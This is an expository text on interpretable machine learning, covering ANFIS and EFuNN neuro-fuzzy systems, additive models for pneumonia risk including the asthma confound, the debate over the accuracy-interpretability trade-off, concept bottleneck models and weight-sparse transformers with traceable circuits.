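One well-known design is ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), which Jang and Sun, in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, describe as a network with five layers. Suppose a bank uses two rules to estimate the percentage risk that an applicant will default, where x is the debt share in percent and y is the number of years in the present job:

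- Rule 1: If the debt share is low and the job is long-held, risk = 0.04x − 0.1y + 2.
- Rule 2: If the debt share is high and the job is recent, risk = 0.4x − 0.5y + 3.

Between 30% and 50%, "high" again rises from degree 0 to degree 1, while "low" falls. "Long-held" rises from 0 for a new job to 1 after ten years, and "recent" falls. For an applicant with a debt share of 35% and four years in the job, the layers compute the following:

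1. The first layer finds the degree of each label. The debt share is low to degree 0.75 and high to degree 0.25. The job is long-held to degree 0.4 and recent to degree 0.6.
2. The second multiplies the degrees within each rule to find how strongly the rule applies: 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 for rule 1 and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for rule 2.
3. The third divides each strength by their total, which gives rule 1 a share of two thirds and rule 2 a share of one third.
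4. The fourth works out each rule's formula, 3% for rule 1 and 15% for rule 2, and multiplies it by the rule's share, giving 2% and 5%.
5. The fifth adds these up to a risk of 7%.

Training can change numbers only in the first and fourth layers. While the labels stay fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the six numbers in the formulas, so least squares, a standard curve-fitting method, finds their best values in one calculation. Gradient descent then adjusts the labels, and the two steps alternate. Jang and Sun found that training took ten times longer without the least-squares step.

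One test of ANFIS used the Mackey–Glass series, an irregular curve generated from an equation. The system had to predict a value six steps ahead from four earlier ones. With two labels for each input, it had 16 rules and 104 parameters. After training on 500 points, its typical error on the next 500 was 0.7% of the curve's standard deviation, compared with 2% for an ordinary neural network with about 540 parameters. The ordinary network's figure came from someone else's earlier work, and real data are much noisier than this curve. Still, a rule-based system was at least competitive on a hard, nonlinear task.

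Each of the 16 ANFIS rules ended in a formula with five coefficients, so a reader had to interpret 80 numbers in the formulas alone. Kruse considers ANFIS harder to interpret than Mamdani-type systems, whose rules end in a label such as "the risk is high".

### Too many rules and labels that stop meaning anything

The number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. If every combination of labels needs its own rule, ten inputs with two labels each need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, which Jang and Sun call prohibitively large. With three labels each, such as low, medium and high, they need 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If each of those rules ends in a formula with ten coefficients and a constant, the formulas contain about 650,000 numbers in total.

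There are ways to reduce the number of rules, but they have drawbacks. One is to divide the inputs with a decision tree, so that the system makes fine distinctions only where it needs them. This makes the rules harder to read because the labels have to fit the branches of the tree and, according to Jang and Sun, usually no longer correspond to plain words such as "small" and "big". Another is to write rules only for combinations that occur in the data, which leaves the system with few rules to apply in unusual cases.

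Training can also make the labels meaningless in a small system. Suppose gradient descent moves "low" in the loan example until it falls from degree 1 at 60% to degree 0 at 80%, while "high" still rises between 30% and 50%. A debt share of 55% is now both completely low and completely high. The predictions may even have improved, because the formulas at the ends of the rules adjust to the labels' new meanings, but an applicant who reads that their debt share is "low" learns nothing from it.

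Kruse lists constraints on training to prevent this. Every label must apply fully to some value and have a single peak or plateau, neighbouring labels must overlap, and labels must not pass each other. The damaged labels in the example still satisfy all of these. An optional constraint requires the degrees for any value to add up to 1. This would rule out the damaged labels, because their degrees add up to 2 at 55%.

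Adding weights to the connections between labels and rules can also make a system harder to read. ARIC, a neuro-fuzzy system that balanced a pole on a moving cart, had such weights, so the same word could mean different things in different rules. Its developers removed them in the next version. Kruse gives no figures for how much such restrictions reduce accuracy, which someone choosing between a neuro-fuzzy system and an ordinary network would want to know.

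There is also little evidence on adjustment. ANFIS can learn continuously if the curve fitting gives recent examples more weight. Jang and Sun describe a forgetting factor, typically between 0.9 and 1, that multiplies the weight of each old example whenever a new one arrives. At 0.95, an example from 50 steps ago counts about 8% as much as a new one. They also argue that each rule covers only part of the range of inputs, so learning a new case should disturb other cases less than in an ordinary network. In the loan example, an applicant with a debt share above 50% can't change rule 1 at all, because the degree of "low" is zero. But many systems use bell-shaped labels, whose degrees never quite reach zero.

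In *Evolving Fuzzy Neural Networks for Supervised/Unsupervised On-line, Knowledge-Based Learning*, Kasabov (2001) takes the opposite view, that systems such as ANFIS suffer catastrophic forgetting when they train on additional data. Neither side supports its claim by training ANFIS on new data and then testing it on the old data.

### A system that adds rules as data arrive

Kasabov's own design, the evolving fuzzy neural network (EFuNN), starts without any rules and doesn't need one for every combination of labels. Each rule describes a cluster of similar examples. When a new example arrives, the system does the following:

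1. It turns the inputs into degrees of labels and finds the rule closest to them.
2. If even the closest rule is too far away, it creates a new rule from the example.
3. If a rule is close enough but predicts the wrong output by more than a set tolerance, it also creates a new rule.
4. Otherwise, it moves the closest rule slightly towards the example. The more examples a rule already covers, the less it moves.

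The distance is the sum of the differences between the degrees, divided by the sum of all the degrees. If a rule describes a debt share that is low to degree 0.9 and high to degree 0.1, and a new applicant's degrees are 0.75 and 0.25, the distance is 0.3/2 = 0.15, so the match is 0.85. If the minimum match is 0.9, Kasabov's starting value, the system makes a new rule. If the minimum is only 0.8 and the rule covers five examples, the rule's degree of "low" moves a fifth of the way toward the applicant's, from 0.9 to 0.87.

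At regular intervals, the system merges rules that are close together and lead to similar outputs. It can also delete old rules that have rarely been the best match. People can add their own rules at any time, or a new input without starting again.

Kasabov also tested the design on the Mackey–Glass series. After a single pass through 1,000 examples, it had 86 rules. The first is that if the most recent value is medium and the three before it are large, the value six steps later will be large. Each label has a degree attached (such as 0.658 for "medium"), and six examples support the rule. Anyone can understand this rule, but 86 separate rules of this kind would not lead a reader to the one-line equation that generated the data.

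Kasabov also shortened the printed rules by dropping every label with a degree below 0.5, although the system uses those degrees. The printed list therefore simplifies the system and has the same fidelity problem as the rules that other researchers extract from ordinary networks after training.

In a second test, the EFuNN learned from 500 points and predicted the next 500, as ANFIS had. Its error was 4.6% of the standard deviation, over six times that of ANFIS, but it needed only one pass through the data, while ANFIS made about 500. So on this task, Kasabov achieved fast learning by giving up accuracy rather than readability.

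He also directly measured how well a system adjusts, which few others have done. An EFuNN learned to recognise spoken English digits from 17 speakers in a quiet room and was then tested on 17 other speakers with office noise in the background. It got 77% right, compared with 57% for an established method that stores typical examples of each digit. When the EFuNN kept learning from the new speakers during the test, its accuracy rose to 86.6%.

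That is a large gain from new data, but Kasabov doesn't report how well the system still recognised the first 17 speakers. He argues that it can't forget them because a new example changes only one rule. That is true of the learning step, but merging changes several rules at once, and deleting a rule is a form of forgetting. If the system deletes rules that match fewer than 1% of examples, it will lose whatever it had learned about speakers with a rare accent.

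The rules for digits were probably not very readable either. There were more than 150 of them, and they referred to coefficients that summarise the spectrum of a sound. Even a rule written in words is hard to read if the reader doesn't understand its inputs, and only a specialist could say what it means for the third coefficient to be large.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Hospital records have readable inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues used these inputs to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that a hospital could treat low-risk patients at home and keep beds for the others.

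Their models were additive, which means that each input makes its own contribution to the result:

score = b + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(blood pressure) + ...

Training learns the functions f1, f2 and so on, which can have any shape. A doctor can look at each one as a graph, for example with age along the bottom and the added risk up the side. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so a score of −2.2 means a risk of 10%. A more flexible version also has terms for selected pairs of inputs, and people can read each of these terms as a coloured map.

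The model's graph for asthma showed that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients, although asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous.

This pattern was in the data. Hospitals knew that these patients were at risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The model had learned the risk of death for asthma patients who received intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that made their risk low.

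A test on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on such data, and neural networks were the most accurate. Another method learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk. The team guessed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They could have corrected the error about asthma, but they worried that the network had learned similar mistakes that no rule had revealed, so they chose not to use it on patients.

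In the additive model, doctors can correct the mistake by editing one graph. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 to the score. A patient whose other contributions add up to −2.2 has a predicted risk of 6.3%. If doctors set asthma's contribution to zero, the risk becomes 10%, and if they raise it to +0.3, it becomes 13%. Leaving asthma out of the training data would be less reliable, because the model could learn much of the same pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing.

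Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. In a second task, with far more patients and almost 4,000 inputs, the models had to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (straight lines only) | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
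| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model with pairs performed best on the first task and almost as well as the best model on the second. The comparison did not include a modern neural network. "Readable" also means something different with 4,000 inputs than with the 46 in the pneumonia data. Nobody will study 4,000 graphs, but a doctor can look at the few that contribute most to one patient's score.

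Caruana and colleagues did not test how well the model adjusts to new data. A hospital could retrain it on recent patients and compare the old and new graphs, and the labels would show which risks had changed. Comparing two files of weights would not show this as clearly. But retraining would bring back the misleading asthma graph, because the new records would reflect the same intensive care. Someone would have to repeat the correction after each retraining or build it into the training procedure.

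### The dispute over accuracy

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and interpretability conflict in prediction. His example was the random forest, his own invention, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. He gave single trees top marks for interpretability and forests top marks for prediction, but a failing grade for interpretability. These are some of the error rates he reported:

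| Task | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Recognising letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops readable models, calls the conflict a myth. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful inputs. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A short list of rules did about as well by predicting an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

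COMPAS is not hard to match, since neither it nor the rules predict arrests very accurately. The example shows that a court gains nothing from a secret formula in this case. But perhaps nobody can predict arrests much better from such data. If so, the example doesn't show that simple rules can match a complex model on a task where there is more to learn.

Breiman and Rudin both rely on the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well. Breiman imagined a statistician who picks the best five of 30 inputs for a linear formula. There are 142,506 ways to choose them, and many of the resulting formulas may be almost equally accurate but differ in which inputs appear to matter. He took this as a warning against trusting any one formula to show which inputs matter. Rudin concludes, more hopefully, that if the set of accurate models is large, it probably contains a readable one.

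The staircase lamp fits Rudin's argument. Networks A, B and C all give the right answer for the four settings of the switches, and so does the rule "exactly one switch is on". But a large set of accurate models doesn't have to include a readable one. There may be countless accurate networks for recognising a cat but no accurate short rule. Rudin's argument is still a good reason to look for a readable model before settling for an opaque one, and people can then measure the difference in accuracy on their own data. She acknowledges that finding a readable model may take more computation and expert knowledge.

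In a larger comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, with 68,500 training runs. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which agrees with the hospital results. A readable model may still be less accurate on some datasets, and a gap of one percentage point may matter to a lender with a million customers.

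### Why images and language are different

All 20 of those datasets were tables, where each column has a fixed meaning and people have often done much of the work of finding useful variables by deciding what to record. Breiman's results also suggest that this matters. The forest barely beat the single tree on diabetes but made only about a third as many mistakes on handwritten digits.

The raw inputs to an image model are the brightness values of pixels, and a single pixel has no fixed meaning. It may belong to a cat in one photograph and to the sky in the next. An additive model would have to use the same rule for how much each pixel's brightness contributes to "cat", wherever the cat is in the photograph.

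A purely additive model cannot represent even the lamp. If the contributions of the two switches add up, the outputs for "both off" and "both on" must have the same sum as the outputs for the two cases with one switch on. For the lamp, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2, so the model needs a term for the pair of switches. Detecting an edge in an image is much the same problem, because an edge is a place where two neighbouring pixels differ. The small camera image used to steer Pomerleau's van had 960 pixels and therefore 460,320 pairs, and recognising a road requires combining far more than two pixels.

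Language has the same difficulty. The word "good" means something different after "very" than after "not", which can be several words away. A useful model has to compute its own intermediate quantities from the raw inputs, and those quantities have no labels after training.

### Giving the intermediate quantities names in advance

A concept bottleneck model deals with this by fixing the intermediate quantities in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict 112 properties that people had named, such as wing colour, from photographs of birds. A simple final step then predicted the species from these properties alone. If the network wrongly predicts that the wing is red, a bird expert can correct the colour and see how the predicted species changes.

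An ordinary network correctly identified 82.5% of the birds, which came from 200 species. The bottleneck model got 80.1% when its two parts trained together and 76.0% when they trained separately. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Only the final step is readable, though, because the part that turns pixels into wing colours is an ordinary network.

The named properties can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. The network gives each property a number rather than a yes or no, say 0.91 or 0.93 for "red wing". If both parts train together, the network may learn to give 0.91 for one red-winged species and 0.93 for another, so the final step can tell them apart by the second decimal place, while a reader sees only that both have red wings. Some of the 4 points that the model gained from joint training may have come from leakage.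 Rounding every number to yes or no would prevent this, but it would also remove legitimate information about how confident the network is.

Koh and colleagues tested one kind of distribution shift by changing the backgrounds of the photographs so that the scenery no longer matched the species as it had in training. The ordinary network then got about 63% of the birds wrong. The bottleneck models did clearly better but still got about half wrong. The researchers didn't measure how easily the models learn from new examples. A new species might need only a few photographs if the existing properties describe it well, but to add a new property, someone has to label the training images again.

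### Language models with few connections

Nobody could list in advance all the properties a language model needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let the model find its own but severely limited the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

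Training begins with all the weights in use. After each step of gradient descent, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each table to zero, and it keeps a smaller share as training continues. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so the model has less opportunity for superposition.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value, and counted the connections in that circuit. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

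In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the place where the quotation began.
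3. It copies the value of the second neuron from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model write a double mark and a negative value a single one.

People can follow this from beginning to end without relying on a replacement model that might differ from the original. Gao and colleagues also tested circuits like these by removing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and the model then did badly at the task.

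Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. This method is unreliable because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it fail by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. Being able to predict unseen errors from the explanation, even in models other than the one it described, is stronger evidence than a plausible label for a neuron.

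Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the whole model, so someone might have found it without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task. In harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

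*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that single weights can be readable when most of the others are zero. It compared two sparse models, one from OpenAI and one trained on simple stories, with two ordinary models, Pythia-70m and another trained on simple stories. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. This is probably because a weight's role depends on the neurons at both ends, and a neuron with five connections is easier to describe than one with 5,000. The same weight can still contribute to several circuits in different ways.

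Gao and colleagues report that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Among models of the same size, those with more zero weights are easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best ordinary ones, but suggest that it might reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

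They also tried using a sparse model to understand an ordinary one, training the two side by side with simple translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the value for "double quotation mark" in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, about when a line of code ends in a colon. The sparse model here is again a replacement model, so someone has to check its fidelity.

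The main experiments don't include any fine-tuning, so it is unclear how easily a sparse model adapts. Training on new examples might disturb fewer old abilities because fewer circuits share the same weights. But the number of nonzero weights is fixed, so a new connection has to displace an old one, and a model with so few weights may have little room for new knowledge. OpenAI has published the models and their circuits, so other researchers could test this. For example, they could fine-tune a model on a language with a third kind of quotation mark, then check whether the 12 nodes still do the same jobs, how many new connections appear, and whether the model can still close the other two kinds.
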